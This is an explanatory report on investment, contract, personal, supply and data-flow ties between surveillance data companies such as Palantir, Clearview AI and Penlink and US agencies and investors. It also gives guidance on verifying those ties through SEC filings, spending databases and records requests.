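# Investor and Government Ties to Surveillance Data Companies, and How to Check Them in Public Records

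## What counts as a tie, and which records can show one

Surveillance data companies collect, sell, combine or analyse data about people for agencies that watch, investigate or detain them, including police forces, immigration services, intelligence agencies and armed forces. The data includes photographs from public websites, phone locations, social media posts, address histories and government files. Much of it was originally created for other purposes, such as targeting advertisements or paying medical bills.

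Agencies pay surveillance data companies, investors own them, staff move between them and public office, and larger technology firms supply the AI models and computing that the companies' products run on. Many of these connections appear in public records such as company registers, procurement notices, financial disclosures and court transcripts, but each record shows only limited facts. A procurement notice can show that an agency agreed to buy a tool but not whether anyone used it, and a share register can show who owns a firm but not who runs it.

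### Four roles, and who fills them

The work divides into collecting data, selling it, joining and analysing it, and supplying the AI or computing underneath.

Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, collects images from the internet and lets customers search them for a face. Its lawyer, Ekeland (2020), wrote to members of Congress that its bots crawl the internet "indexing, copying, and caching publicly available information". By February 2026 the collection held more than 60 billion images, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*.

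Data brokers buy or gather personal data and sell it. LexisNexis, which many people know as a legal research service, sells large amounts of it to law enforcement. Officials call a dataset that anyone can buy "commercially available information", and an agency can buy it like any other customer.

Palantir, which Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and three others founded in 2003, makes software that connects and analyses a customer's separate data sources so that staff can search them together. In an undated reply to human rights allegations, Palantir wrote that it provides no "surveillance or collection tools" and is not "a data retailer or data broker". Palantir's *Privacy Statement* calls the company a "data processor" and says its customers control what data they put in. However, a firm can be a surveillance data company without owning any records, because joining files is often how an officer gets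 from a name to an address.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Microsoft, which rents out servers through its Azure cloud, are suppliers of what runs underneath.

Some firms fill more than one role. Penlink, a US company that dates from 1987 and sells wiretap software to police, now also sells Tangles, which searches and profiles people across social media and the web, and Webloc, which shows where phones have been. According to documents cited in *Uncovering Webloc*, a study from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab (Christl, Perry and colleagues, 2026), Webloc draws on data from up to 500 million mobile devices and reaches back as far as three years. Penlink is also a data broker. It told the Citizen Lab in April that it has registered as one in multiple jurisdictions (Penlink, 2026), so anyone can look it up in state broker registries. Penlink disputes the study, and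 in a July statement to the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, it complained of "significant inaccuracies and mischaracterizations" (Penlink, 2026).

Persona checks identity documents and selfies for online services and is the subject of a disputed claim about a link between OpenAI and the US government.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) appears more often in this report than any other agency. It includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the borders and ports of entry. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance, matter because their files on taxpayers and patients can help locate people.

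### Five kinds of tie

A tie is a documented relation of one of five kinds: investment, contract, personal, supply or data flow.

In an investment tie, one party owns a share of another. Spire Capital, a US investment firm, bought Webloc's Israeli developer, Cobwebs Technologies, in 2023 and merged it with Penlink, which Spire also owned. In-Q-Tel, a venture firm affiliated with the CIA, and Thiel's Founders Fund have both invested in Palantir.

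A contract tie commits an agency to pay a firm. CBP, for example, has a $225,000 one-year base contract with Clearview AI for 15 software licences, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*.

A personal tie is a connection through someone's job, shareholding or donation. For example, MPR News reported in *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era* that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, hired many former Palantir employees.

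A supply tie exists when one firm's product uses another firm's AI or computing. The Information reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had served the US government through Palantir for over a year, and that Palantir's customers used Anthropic's models to find patterns in classified data. Penlink's tools have a supply tie for computing. Christl and colleagues attribute 298 active hosts to Cobwebs, and 219 of them are in data centres related to Microsoft's Azure.

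A data flow tie exists where data moves from one party to another. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on procurement records, that ICE plans to pay LexisNexis millions of dollars more for data it can feed into a Palantir platform. LexisNexis sells the data, Palantir's software joins it to other sources, and ICE acts on the result. It would be wrong to write that Palantir "collects" this data, even though the data ends up in its software.

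### Three grades of evidence

Claims about ties often go beyond what the records show, so each claim needs a grade. A claim is *documented* if it appears in a record, *inferred* if someone has reasoned to it from records, and *asserted* if someone makes it and no record is available. Strictly, an inferred or asserted relation is only a possible tie.

Records from the sheriff's office of San Joaquin County, California, show the difference between a documented purchase and an inferred one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, sued for the records. Trujillo and Lipton (2025) report in *Victory! Pen-Link's Police Tools Are Not Secret* that the settlement revealed the office paid $180,000 in late 2023 for a two-year subscription to Tangles. The price quote also offered Webloc as an option, but the purchase order does not include it. Christl and colleagues therefore list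 the office as a "potential" Webloc customer, and the records support no stronger claim.

They also grade their technical findings by confidence. They have high confidence that web addresses that displayed a Tangles login page belong to working Tangles systems, and medium confidence for addresses that only followed the same naming pattern.

One example of an assertion comes from Michael McGrath, former chief executive of i2, a data analytics firm that competes with Palantir. McGrath told NPR that connections to Thiel and Musk make Palantir's deals "come faster without a lot of negotiation and pressure". McGrath knows the industry and may be right, but also ran a rival and cited no contract whose timing would support the claim. Palantir declined to comment for that story, but it has defended its contracts in the past by pointing to its work for administrations of both parties.

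The grade given to a tie can change as new records surface. In April 2026, Austrian, Dutch and Romanian ministries refused to tell the Citizen Lab whether they used Webloc. By November, *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System* (Mackay, 2026) listed the Austrian interior ministry as a confirmed customer. Christl and colleagues had also suggested further research into possible purchases in the Netherlands, Mexico, Vietnam and Singapore. A Bloomberg investigation has since identified customers in three of the four. Mackay does not name Vietnam, and a claim about a Vietnamese customer remains an inference from a reseller's website and a technical document.

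### What the records leave out

| Kind of tie | Records that can show it | What those records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Company registers, stock-market filings, investors' announcements | Whether the investor steers the firm or sees its data; often, the people behind a fund |
| Contract | Federal spending data, procurement notices, purchase orders, council papers, justifications for sole-source awards (contracts that go to one firm without competition) | Whether anyone uses the product, how often and on whom; sometimes the price |
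| Personal | Officials' financial disclosures, lobbying registers, campaign-finance filings, staff biographies | Whether the person influenced any decision |
| Supply | AI use case inventories (US agencies' yearly public lists of their AI uses), listings from FedRAMP (the US programme that assesses cloud security), software marketplaces, server addresses | Which customer runs which model for what task; whether the supplier can see the use |
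| Data flow | Statements of work, data-sharing agreements, privacy assessments, data broker registries, sworn testimony | Which records moved, how many people they cover, what the agency did with them |

A contract doesn't show how much an agency uses what it bought. Robert Cekada, director of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), acknowledged the bureau's Webloc contract at a congressional hearing but said the bureau had not used the system in a criminal case because it lacked policies for doing so. His office later reported more than 340 searches, over 222 of them linked to active case numbers, according to SC Media's *ATF cancels contract for ad-surveillance technology after privacy concerns* (2026). Those searches came to light only after questions from Congress.

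Some records omit important details, and others are missing altogether. In October 2026 ICE dropped a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for the system that tracks US visa screening and moved the system onto Palantir's Foundry platform. As Tang (2026) points out in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, the sole-source justification contains no price, schedule or reason for choosing Palantir. The government never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, a Palantir tool that gives ICE officers leads and addresses, according to Loftus (2026) in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*.

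A missing record does not prove whether a tie exists. The Citizen Lab sent 96 information requests to European and British bodies about Webloc. Five UK police forces confirmed that they held no information, and 39 would neither confirm nor deny holding any. Europol, the EU's police agency, confirmed that it held information but refused to release it. Only a confirmation that a force holds no information is evidence that it has no tie to the product, and that evidence is limited to what is in the force's files.

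### Why people disagree about these ties

Critics think power is too concentrated. The *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026) from AFSC, a Quaker group that campaigns against Palantir, reports over $287 million in ICE awards to the company since 2011, followed in February 2026 by a DHS purchasing agreement worth up to $1 billion. The $1 billion is a ceiling, and DHS may spend less. In an April 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026), more than thirty members of Congress objected that tools from Clearview AI, Penlink and others contribute to a "mass surveillance ecosystem" that "appears to operate in conjunction with" Palantir's platforms. They also asked DHS for a list of its Palantir contracts and of the datasets inside the systems, so they were still inferring how the tools fit together.

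Political donations also raise concerns about conflict of interest. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Investigation* that Karp, Palantir's chief executive, gave $1 million in late 2024 to MAGA Inc., a committee supporting Donald Trump. Karp has also backed Democrats, including Kamala Harris. A donation record cannot show that a donor got anything in return, and critics answer that this is why such ties deserve scrutiny before a contract, not only after a scandal.

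Police generally need a warrant to get location data from a phone company, but an agency that buys similar data from a broker may never go before a judge. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation into such purchases by ICE and other agencies. Penlink says that its suppliers obtain users' consent and that its customers must obey the law.

Defenders point out that agencies have to find people, solve crimes and replace old computer systems, and that investment and procurement are lawful and ordinary. Penlink says its customers use its tools to locate kidnapped children and fight human trafficking. In a 6 March letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Palantir (2026) notes that it has worked with ICE since the first Obama administration and that talks on its recent ICE pilot began under Biden. Above all, defenders argue that agencies decide what to buy and how to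 use it, and that a vendor is responsible for its software, not for government policy.

That last argument is the hardest to assess, because the vendors also describe choices of their own. Palantir says it regularly turns down work and assesses risks when it designs workflows with existing customers. Penlink says it vets buyers outside the United States, refuses some of them, and forbids human rights abuse in its licence. A company that can refuse a customer has at least some say in what its product does, though probably much less once an agency has the software. Fortune (2026) described a similar fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether the company can write limits on the use of its models into contracts.

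Palantir and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) disagree partly about facts. Palantir says that ELITE finds likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders. EFF points to sworn testimony in Oregon that ICE agents used the tool to decide where to conduct sweeps, and to a leaked user guide with instructions for displaying every target in a dataset. More records could settle that question, but not the rest of the dispute, which is about standards. EFF argues that lawful use is not enough if the foreseeable result is abuse, and Palantir itself calls its legal duties only "the floor" of its risk assessments.

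### The error of chaining ties

The most common mistake with this kind of evidence is to infer a third tie from two others. Records may show that A funds B and that A founded C, but those records don't show that B works with C, because an investor can own shares in two firms that have never communicated.

Palantir's contracts with ICE are not enough to connect its software to CBP's conduct, even though both agencies belong to DHS. Palantir has said that it has no contract with CBP and provides it no services. EFF accepted the correction and found that the available evidence supports it, but noted that Palantir had not ruled out such work in future. The denial is current as of March 2026 and would need to be checked again later.

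In a related objection to talk of a government "mega-database", Palantir correctly points out that separate contracts with several departments are not evidence of one joined system. EFF replies that it never alleged a single database, and that its concern is a single interface through which ICE can query many. For an agent using that interface, the difference may not matter. Contract totals can't show which description is accurate, but a data-sharing agreement or an audit log might.

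An ownership record also shows only who holds a stake. Omri Timianker, who founded Cobwebs and now oversees Penlink's international operations, holds an indirect interest in the spyware vendor Quadream, according to corporate records that Christl and colleagues traced. Those records do not show that Penlink sells, uses or has ever handled Quadream's spyware, which would take separate evidence such as a contract, an invoice or a shared server. Cox's LexisNexis story does have a direct record of the connection it draws, because the procurement papers concern data for a Palantir platform. Even those papers show only what ICE planned in August 2026, not what has since been delivered.

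## Finding out who owns and funds a company

A search for a company's owners starts with its exact legal name, because registers and stock-market filings use legal names, while news stories often use brand names. For example, the cover of Palantir's annual report for 2025 identifies the company as Palantir Technologies Inc., incorporated in Delaware, and lists its employer identification number, which the IRS issues to each business. Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), filed before its shares began trading, lists a different head office but the same number, so both documents describe the same company.

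Someone who searches only for "Penlink" can miss records under two other names. The company's legal name is Pen-Link, Ltd., and Tangles and Webloc belonged to a separate company, Cobwebs Technologies, until 2023.

### Which records to open

For a company listed in the United States, the main records are its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, which are free online. The first to check is the prospectus, whose ownership table lists the main holders just before trading starts. The annual report updates the number of shares. The proxy statement, sent to shareholders before each annual meeting, shows how many votes each class of share carries and who holds them. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of shares must file a Schedule 13D, or a shorter Schedule 13G if they are not trying to influence control of the company.

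Websites that repackage these filings make them easier to find, but researchers still need to read the originals. Blarkad's *Palantir Technologies Inc* lists Palantir as the holder of its own shares in three 2026 filings, which looks like a labelling error. It also shows the fund manager The Vanguard Group with 0% in March 2026 and Vanguard Capital Management with 7.28% in April. The holding probably moved between the two Vanguard companies, but the March filing alone would suggest that Vanguard had sold its shares.

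Private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish a list of shareholders, so the evidence comes in pieces:

- Securities notices. A company that raises money privately usually files a Form D with the SEC. The form gives the amount raised and names directors and executives, but it does not name the investors. Palantir, while still private, disclosed more than $196 million of funding in an SEC filing in September 2013.
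- Funding announcements. These do name investors, though the company and its backers choose which ones to mention.
- Company registers. Britain's register identifies people who control more than 25% of a company. Delaware's does not publish shareholders at all.
- Court papers. A lawsuit can bring out a valuation or a stake that appears nowhere else, as happened with Clearview AI.

A non-profit investor has no shareholders, but it files a yearly tax return, Form 990, which is public. The return shows income, assets and senior staff's pay. It usually leaves out donors' names, and it doesn't have to list the companies the investor has backed.

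### How In-Q-Tel works

The CIA founded In-Q-Tel in 1999 to bring Silicon Valley technology into intelligence work. The CIA funds In-Q-Tel but does not own it. In-Q-Tel is a legally independent non-profit corporation that works under contract to the CIA and other agencies.

In-Q-Tel received $103.3 million of its $108.3 million revenue from contributions in the year to March 2024, according to the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc*. The return's summary figures don't separate CIA money from other agencies' money. Revenue rose to $132.1 million the following year, according to GiveRadar's *In-Q-Tel Inc*. Civic Intelligence, another site that reproduces tax data, shows total assets of $980.6 million at the end of that year. About $506 million of this was in "program related" investments, the tax category for investments that serve a non-profit's mission, and $362 million was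 in publicly traded securities.

*Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) reports that In-Q-Tel has nearly 200 employees and has backed more than 800 companies, some of them secretly. In-Q-Tel would not disclose how much it has invested in total, but German used 25 years of tax disclosures to estimate that it was at least $1.8 billion.

An office inside the CIA collects technical problems that agencies want solved and passes them to In-Q-Tel, whose staff look into about 1,000 companies a year. Specialists then vet the promising ones. One chief executive described "a bunch of PhDs" questioning the company for two or three months. If In-Q-Tel goes ahead, it can buy only shares or combine its money with an agreement to develop the technology for government users. Defense Tech Signals, an industry newsletter, puts typical share-only deals at $250,000 to $500,000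 and development agreements at $500,000 to $3 million.

After In-Q-Tel invests in a company, agency staff test the product in a pilot, and the agency adopts it if they decide to keep it. In-Q-Tel measures its success by pilots and adoptions ahead of profit. German gives the example of Altaeros, which makes a self-flying blimp that carries communications equipment. The blimp tore apart at a demonstration, and the agency that wanted it, which German could not name, suggested that Altaeros buy stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers. Altaeros did, and the blimp worked. An ordinary venture fund probably could not have made that introduction.

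In-Q-Tel also passes information, mainly about technology, to intelligence agencies. It typically gets an advisory position on a company's board, and it briefs the agencies even on companies it decides not to fund. An advisory position doesn't give an investor access to the personal data in customers' systems.

The arrangement has drawn criticism over conflicts of interest. The Wall Street Journal reported that almost half of the trustees serving in 2016 had financial links to firms backed by In-Q-Tel. Sue Gordon, the former CIA officer who drove In-Q-Tel's creation, answered complaints about executive pay by telling German that journalists "don't write the story of what exists because of it". That is a fair point about results, but it doesn't address the trustees' financial links.

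### Palantir's early money

Most accounts say In-Q-Tel put about $2 million into Palantir. Book Summaries' *The Philosopher in the Valley*, an unsigned summary of Michael Steinberger's 2025 book about Alex Karp, gives $1.25 million. Both could be right if one figure is a first payment and the other a total, but that is a guess. In-Q-Tel's tax returns from the period might help, but ProPublica has them only as documents, without extracted figures, and a return doesn't have to list investments by company. Palantir's share ledger would settle the amount, but it is private. For now, the safest wording is "between $1.25 million and about $2 million".

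Quartz dates In-Q-Tel's investment in Palantir to 2006. Palantir reportedly raised $18 million in two funding rounds that year, and Thiel and his venture fund had largely covered the company's initial cost of about $30 million. Even at $2 million, In-Q-Tel's contribution was small compared with either sum. In 2015, Palantir raised $880 million in a single round, 440 times that $2 million.

In-Q-Tel's introductions to intelligence analysts probably mattered more than its money. According to the same book summary, Palantir co-founder Stephen Cohen and a colleague, Aki Jain, made roughly 200 trips to CIA headquarters while they developed the company's first product, Gotham. For two years, Palantir kept revising its software in response to the analysts. It did not give In-Q-Tel or its other early investors board seats. The documented influence therefore came from future users' requests, and there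 is no sign that In-Q-Tel had a vote on how Palantir was run.

It is harder to establish whether In-Q-Tel still owned shares when Palantir listed in September 2020. The S-1's ownership table lists every holder of more than 5% of a class of shares. In-Q-Tel is not among them, but it could still have had a valuable stake. Palantir expected to have about 1.09 billion Class B shares, so a holder could have owned up to 54 million without exceeding 5%. At $5.35 a share, the average price in private trades that year, those would have been worth about $290 million. The table also has a section for smaller holders who registered their shares for sale, but Palantir had not yet filled it in in the August 2020 version, so the next place to look is the final prospectus.

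Sherwood News reports that In-Q-Tel no longer holds a stake in Palantir, but cites no record. Fortune (2021) noted that In-Q-Tel listed Palantir in its portfolio but did not say whether it still held a stake. The exit is plausible, but neither source documents it.

In-Q-Tel's tax returns show that its revenue rose from $133.4 million to $324.4 million in the year to March 2021. Most of the increase was in program services revenue, which rose from zero to $202 million. Program services revenue was negative in the year to March 2024, so it presumably includes gains and losses on investments. The summary figures don't include the names of the companies involved. A sale of Palantir shares would fit the timing, since Palantir listed in the year to March 2021, but so would gains on other companies in the portfolio.

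Founders Fund, the venture firm that Thiel co-founded, is much easier to find. The S-1 lists it as holding 139.9 million Class B shares, which is 12.7% of that class and between 8% and 9% of all shares. The table also lists Thiel himself with 29.8% of Class B. According to a footnote, his total already includes the Founders Fund shares, so adding the two percentages would count those shares twice.

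### How 7% of the shares carries half the votes

Palantir has three classes of share. Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class F shares carry a variable number of votes, and all 1,005,000 of them are held in a trust that votes on the instructions of three founders: Karp, Cohen and Thiel.

Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the holdings on 6 April 2026, from which the effect of each class can be worked out.

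| | Founders and their affiliates | All other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of all classes | 170.4 million (7.1%) | 2,226.8 million (92.9%) |
| Votes from Class A and Class B | 1,016.2 million (30.8%) | 2,282.0 million (69.2%) |
| Votes on electing directors, with Class F added | 2,282.0 million (49.999999%) | 2,282.0 million (50.000001%) |

The ten-vote shares lift the founders from 7.1% to 30.8%. Class F does the rest through a formula. If T is the total number of Class A and Class B votes and H is the number that the founders and their affiliates already hold, the Class F votes, F, are

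F = 0.49999999 × (T + F) − H

With T at 3,298,279,196 and H at 1,016,238,156, F comes to 1,265,802,792 votes, or about 1,260 for each Class F share. In the election of directors, the other shareholders together have 92 more votes than the founders. They could outvote the founders only by voting practically all their shares the same way.

The formula also lets the founders sell shares without losing votes, as long as they keep a minimum holding. When H falls, F rises to make up the difference. In mid-2020 the three founders and their affiliates held about 371 million shares, or roughly 23% of the company, excluding options and warrants. Their holding has since fallen by more than half, but the formula still gives them the same share of the votes.

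The founders cast 48.1% of the votes on directors together under the voting agreement. Thiel can separately direct about 1.9% more through shares his affiliates hold outside the agreement.

Vanguard's April 2026 filing lists 166.9 million Palantir Class A shares, almost as many as the founders' 170.4 million, but Vanguard's shares carry only about 3.7% of the votes on directors. In a headline, an investor's percentage of Palantir should be identified as a percentage of a share class, the whole company or the votes.

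### Owners with other kinds of power

Penlink's owner, Spire Capital, has the most direct control of any investor discussed here. Spire is a private equity firm, which means it buys companies, usually outright or with a controlling stake, and aims to sell them later at a profit. It reportedly paid $200 million for Cobwebs in July 2023. Because it owned both firms, it could merge Cobwebs with Penlink and put wiretap software and phone-location tools under one management. The merger doesn't show that anyone at Spire has looked at location data. The investors in Spire's own funds are mostly not public, but public pension funds often publish lists of the private equity funds they have invested in, and searching those lists may identify some of Spire's investors.

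Clearview AI began with venture backing. Peter Thiel's spokesman told the New York Times in 2020 that Thiel had given the company's founder $200,000 in 2017, that the money later converted into shares, and that Thiel was not involved in the company.

People whose faces Clearview had collected sued under privacy laws, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement that gave them an interest equal to 23% of the company. This was worth about $51.75 million at the $225 million valuation the parties used. The two sides negotiated the stake, though news reports often describe it as court-ordered.

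The settlement gives the people who objected to being in Clearview's database a claim on the company's value. They therefore gain if Clearview does well, but they have no say over which agencies it serves. The claim turns into money if Clearview lists on a stock market, merges or is sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official can demand 17% of its revenue for a period ending in September 2027, or sell the claim to someone else.

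Public pension funds in 30 US states reportedly own Palantir shares. Anyone can check a particular fund through its published holdings or, if it manages a large portfolio itself, through Form 13F, a quarterly list of US-listed shares that big investors file with the SEC. Funds that track the S&P 500 index buy its members automatically, and Palantir joined in September 2024, so a holding may not reflect a decision about the company. A pension fund can still vote its shares or back a shareholder proposal, but the founders control nearly half the votes.

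These forms of ownership give an investor different rights. The table describes the usual position, and a particular contract can change it.

| Investor | Directors | Votes | Information | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private equity owner, such as Spire | Appoints most or all of them | Usually a majority | Internal accounts and plans | Can sell the whole company |
| Venture investor, such as Founders Fund | Sometimes one seat, or an observer | In line with its shares, plus any vetoes it negotiates | Whatever its contract provides | Difficult until the firm lists or finds a buyer |
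| Clearview settlement class | None | None; the settlement concerns payment | What the settlement and the court provide | Through the court-appointed official |
| Passive shareholder, such as a pension fund | None on its own | One per Class A share, in Palantir's case | Public filings | Any trading day |

The table does not include customers' data. An owner with enough control could order a company to open its systems, subject to the law and the company's contracts, but that would be a separate act, and showing that it happened would require separate evidence.

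### Shared investors and investor datasets

Investors can introduce companies to each other, so a shared investor is a good reason to look for a contract or technical connection between two companies. Founders Fund, for example, has backed both Palantir and Persona, and Thiel has put money into both Palantir and Clearview. But a shared investor isn't enough to show that two companies exchange data. In-Q-Tel's 800 companies alone make about 320,000 possible pairs, most of which have probably never exchanged any.

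Datasets of investors speed up the search for such overlaps. The most useful one for spyware, software that breaks into phones and computers, is *Mythical Beasts* from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The first edition, in 2024, mapped 435 entities in 42 countries, including 49 spyware vendors, 32 holding companies and 95 investors. The Council expanded it in 2025. It is a good place to check a firm such as Quadream, but a company that sells facial recognition or combines government records can be missing because it doesn't make spyware.

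The Silicon Valley Defense Group publishes the NatSec100, a yearly ranking of venture-backed defence start-ups. German found In-Q-Tel among the investors in 32 of the 100 companies on the 2025 list. The ranking covers only private companies, so it excludes Palantir. In-Q-Tel's secret investments would not appear in either dataset.

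## Reading government contracts without misreading the sums

US agencies must report most of what they buy, so a contract usually leaves more public records than a shareholding. But those records can list several different sums for the same purchase, and headlines tend to use the largest.

### Ceilings, obligations and orders

On 12 February 2026, DHS signed a department-wide agreement to buy Palantir software. FPDS (2026), the federal database where contracting officers record awards, lists the agreement's total value as $1 billion and the money committed as $0.00.

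Both figures are correct. The $1 billion is the ceiling, or upper limit. The zero is the obligation, the money that the government has legally committed so far. DHS had committed nothing because it had signed a blanket purchase agreement, which only sets the terms for later purchases. A DHS agency commits money when it places an order under the agreement. SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI and data analytics* (2026) explained this at the time, though its headline used the ceiling.

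By 28 May, agencies had obligated $104.9 million through orders under the agreement, according to HigherGov (2026), a commercial site that repackages federal contract data. Those orders could reach $186.2 million if the agencies took up every option. A reporter writing that day could have described the agreement as worth $105 million, $186 million or $1 billion.

An agency changes an existing contract or order through a modification, which can add work, move the end date, and add or withdraw money. Spending databases list the amount each modification added or removed, along with a running total for the award. Adding the individual amounts to the running total counts the same money twice.

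An agency can also cancel part of an obligation before paying it, so the amount obligated may be more than the amount paid. USAspending, the free public database of federal spending, lists payments separately as "outlays".

### From a headline to the contract

The first step is to find the award number. It sometimes appears in news stories and in trackers such as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The project's entry on ImmigrationOS, a Palantir system for ICE, lists order 70CTD022FR0000170. Otherwise, a researcher can search USAspending for the company's legal name or its Unique Entity ID, a code that the government gives each organisation it deals with. Palantir's is FSY4LVSBGWB7.

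An award number identifies the office, the fiscal year and the type of award. In 70CTD022FR0000170, the first six characters identify the ICE office that placed the order, "22" is the fiscal year and "F" means an order under another contract. An "A" in the same position, as in the DHS agreement's 70RTAC26A00000001, means a blanket purchase agreement.

The next step is to search for the number on SAM, the government site that carries requests for bids, award notices and justifications for sole-source awards. Notices often become inactive after 30 days, so the search has to include inactive ones. Searching for the product's name as well can catch notices in which officials mistyped the number. A September 2025 notice for ImmigrationOS, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support*, leaves a zero out of the order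 number, so an exact search for the correct number would miss it.

The statement of work describes what the company must deliver and often who will use the system and what data it will handle. Agencies sometimes attach it to a request for bids. If the contract was awarded without competition, readers usually have to request the statement under the Freedom of Information Act.

*Palantir*, a request Bastien Corbeil filed with ICE through the public-records site MuckRock, lists each contract by award number and signing date, and asks for the amendments, statements of work and change orders as well as the original contract. It is a good model because an official can look up those files without having to decide what the requester meant. A request for "everything about Palantir" would probably lead to a long argument about scope.

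Even a successful records request may leave gaps. ICE (2019) released its 2014 Palantir contract to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US research and advocacy group. The contract includes a perpetual licence for Palantir's Gotham software, with case management, for 10,000 users. ICE blacked out the prices under the exemption for confidential business information. Spending data gives exact sums but only a line or two about the product, so researchers usually need both the contract and the spending data.

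### What a sole-source justification shows

The FPDS entry for the DHS agreement contains both "Full and Open Competition" and "Only One Source". The first phrase describes the parent contract, which places Palantir on the Federal Supply Schedule, a government-wide catalogue that many sellers can apply to join. The second describes how DHS chose Palantir from that catalogue. DHS received one offer. "Sole-source" is therefore a more accurate description of the agreement than "competitive", although a journalist could quote the entry to support the latter.

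Sometimes several companies could have bid and only one did, so a single offer does not prove that the agency excluded the others. The field for limited sources, or the justification itself, shows whether it did.

Justifications also show how an agency defined its needs. In a 2025 notice about case management software, ICE wrote that its market research had found no vendor other than Palantir that could do the work. One of ICE's minimum requirements was a single platform for both case management and data analysis. ICE may have good reasons for this, since moving files between two systems takes time and causes errors, but it would probably have had more companies to choose from if it had been willing to connect two products. The notice summarises the conclusion of the market research, and an outsider would need the research itself to test it.

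The delay between an award and the publication of its justification also varies. The *Limited Source Justification* (2024) for a 2024 purchase of Gotham licences under the same parent contract appeared on SAM five days after the award. The justification for the $1 billion DHS agreement appeared on 14 May 2026, three months after DHS signed, according to Govly's *DHS Blanket Purchase Agreement for Palantir Investigative Case Management System* (2026). By then, ICE had placed an $86.3 million order.

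Contracts awarded without competition made up 14.8% of federal awards in the first half of 2026, up from 12.6% a year earlier, according to a Defense One (2026) story about a Pentagon memo on buying from Palantir. Federal rules allow these contracts if the agency documents its reasons.

### How a seller can be missing from the data

Many agencies buy software through resellers. The spending database then lists the reseller as the recipient, and the software's maker may appear only in the description or not at all. WIRED's *All the Ways Big Tech Fuels ICE and CBP* says it is unclear in such cases whether the maker knows that ICE or CBP is using its product. Searching descriptions for product names such as "Gotham" or "Foundry" finds some of these sales. Subcontracts cause a similar problem, because the award lists the main contractor.

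Framework agreements, which set terms for later orders, can also hide purchases. The DHS agreement's own entry, for example, still lists an obligation of zero, and the spending appears under the orders, which have different numbers and sometimes come from different agencies. Each order can also go ahead without a new public request for bids. beSpacific's *February 2026* (2026), a review of ICE spending, warns that a growing share of the agency's buying goes through opaque contract arrangements and away from public portals.

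Classified contracts do not appear in the public databases, so an empty search result for an intelligence agency doesn't show that it has no contracts. The Pentagon's unclassified awards appear about 90 days late. The company's accounts include classified work in total revenue but don't itemise it.

### The ICE contracts from 2014 to 2026

ICE has used Palantir's Investigative Case Management system, or ICM, for more than a decade. The main awards are:

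| Date | Award | Sum | What the sum measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First ICM contract | $41 million | Contract value |
| 2019 | Follow-on order | $49.9 million | Amount ICE justified |
| September 2022 | New order for up to five years | $95.9 million | Potential value at signing |
| April 2025 | Modification for an ImmigrationOS prototype | About $30 million | Addition to the 2022 order |
| September 2025 | Modification to continue ImmigrationOS | About $30 million | Addition to the 2022 order |
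| February 2026 | DHS-wide agreement | $1 billion | Ceiling, with nothing obligated |
| May 2026 | One-year ICE order under the DHS agreement | $86.3 million | Obligation |

The 2014 figure comes from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations*. ICE (2019) justified spending $49,874,018 on the follow-on order, which covered support and improvements to ICM, without opening the work to other suppliers.

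In April 2025, ICE wanted new software, ImmigrationOS, to help select people for arrest, track people who leave the country on their own, and manage deportations. According to ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), the agency cited urgency and modified the 2022 order instead of signing a new contract, so that it could have a prototype before 25 September.

On 25 September, ICE awarded Palantir roughly the same amount again for licences and maintenance. This time the justification was that only Palantir could provide the specialised software, according to ExecutiveGov, which also reports that ImmigrationOS is built on ICM. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put the total for ImmigrationOS at about $60 million.

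The April decision made the September one much easier to justify. ICE first chose Palantir because another supplier would have taken too long, and by September it had a working prototype that depended on Palantir's software. Changing supplier then would have been slow and costly, so ICE's argument, taken by itself, was reasonable. But no other company had a chance to compete for ImmigrationOS at either stage.

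Because ImmigrationOS began as a modification, it has no award number of its own. The HigherGov page for the 2022 order shows that its potential value rose from $95.9 million to $159.4 million, an increase of $63.5 million. The two ImmigrationOS awards account for nearly all of that increase, so adding "the $60 million ImmigrationOS contract" to the order's current value would count the money twice.

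The 2022 order could have run until September 2027, but in April 2026 its end date was 4 May, and ICE had obligated $150.7 million on it. The $86.3 million order under the DHS agreement began on 5 May, according to another HigherGov page, and pays for modernising the case management system used by ICE's deportation branch. This sounds like a continuation of ImmigrationOS, but that is an inference because the order's public description does not use the name. A researcher who followed only the 2022 order would see the spending stop and might conclude that ICE had dropped Palantir.

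### Why published ICE totals differ

Published figures for what ICE pays Palantir range from about $60 million to $287 million. They mostly measure different things.

| Source | Figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFSC | Over $287 million | 2011 to early 2026 | ICE contract awards |
| HigherGov | $139.3 million | September 2022 to September 2025 | Obligations on one order |
| WIRED | $121.9 million | Since 2023 | ICE payments and obligations |
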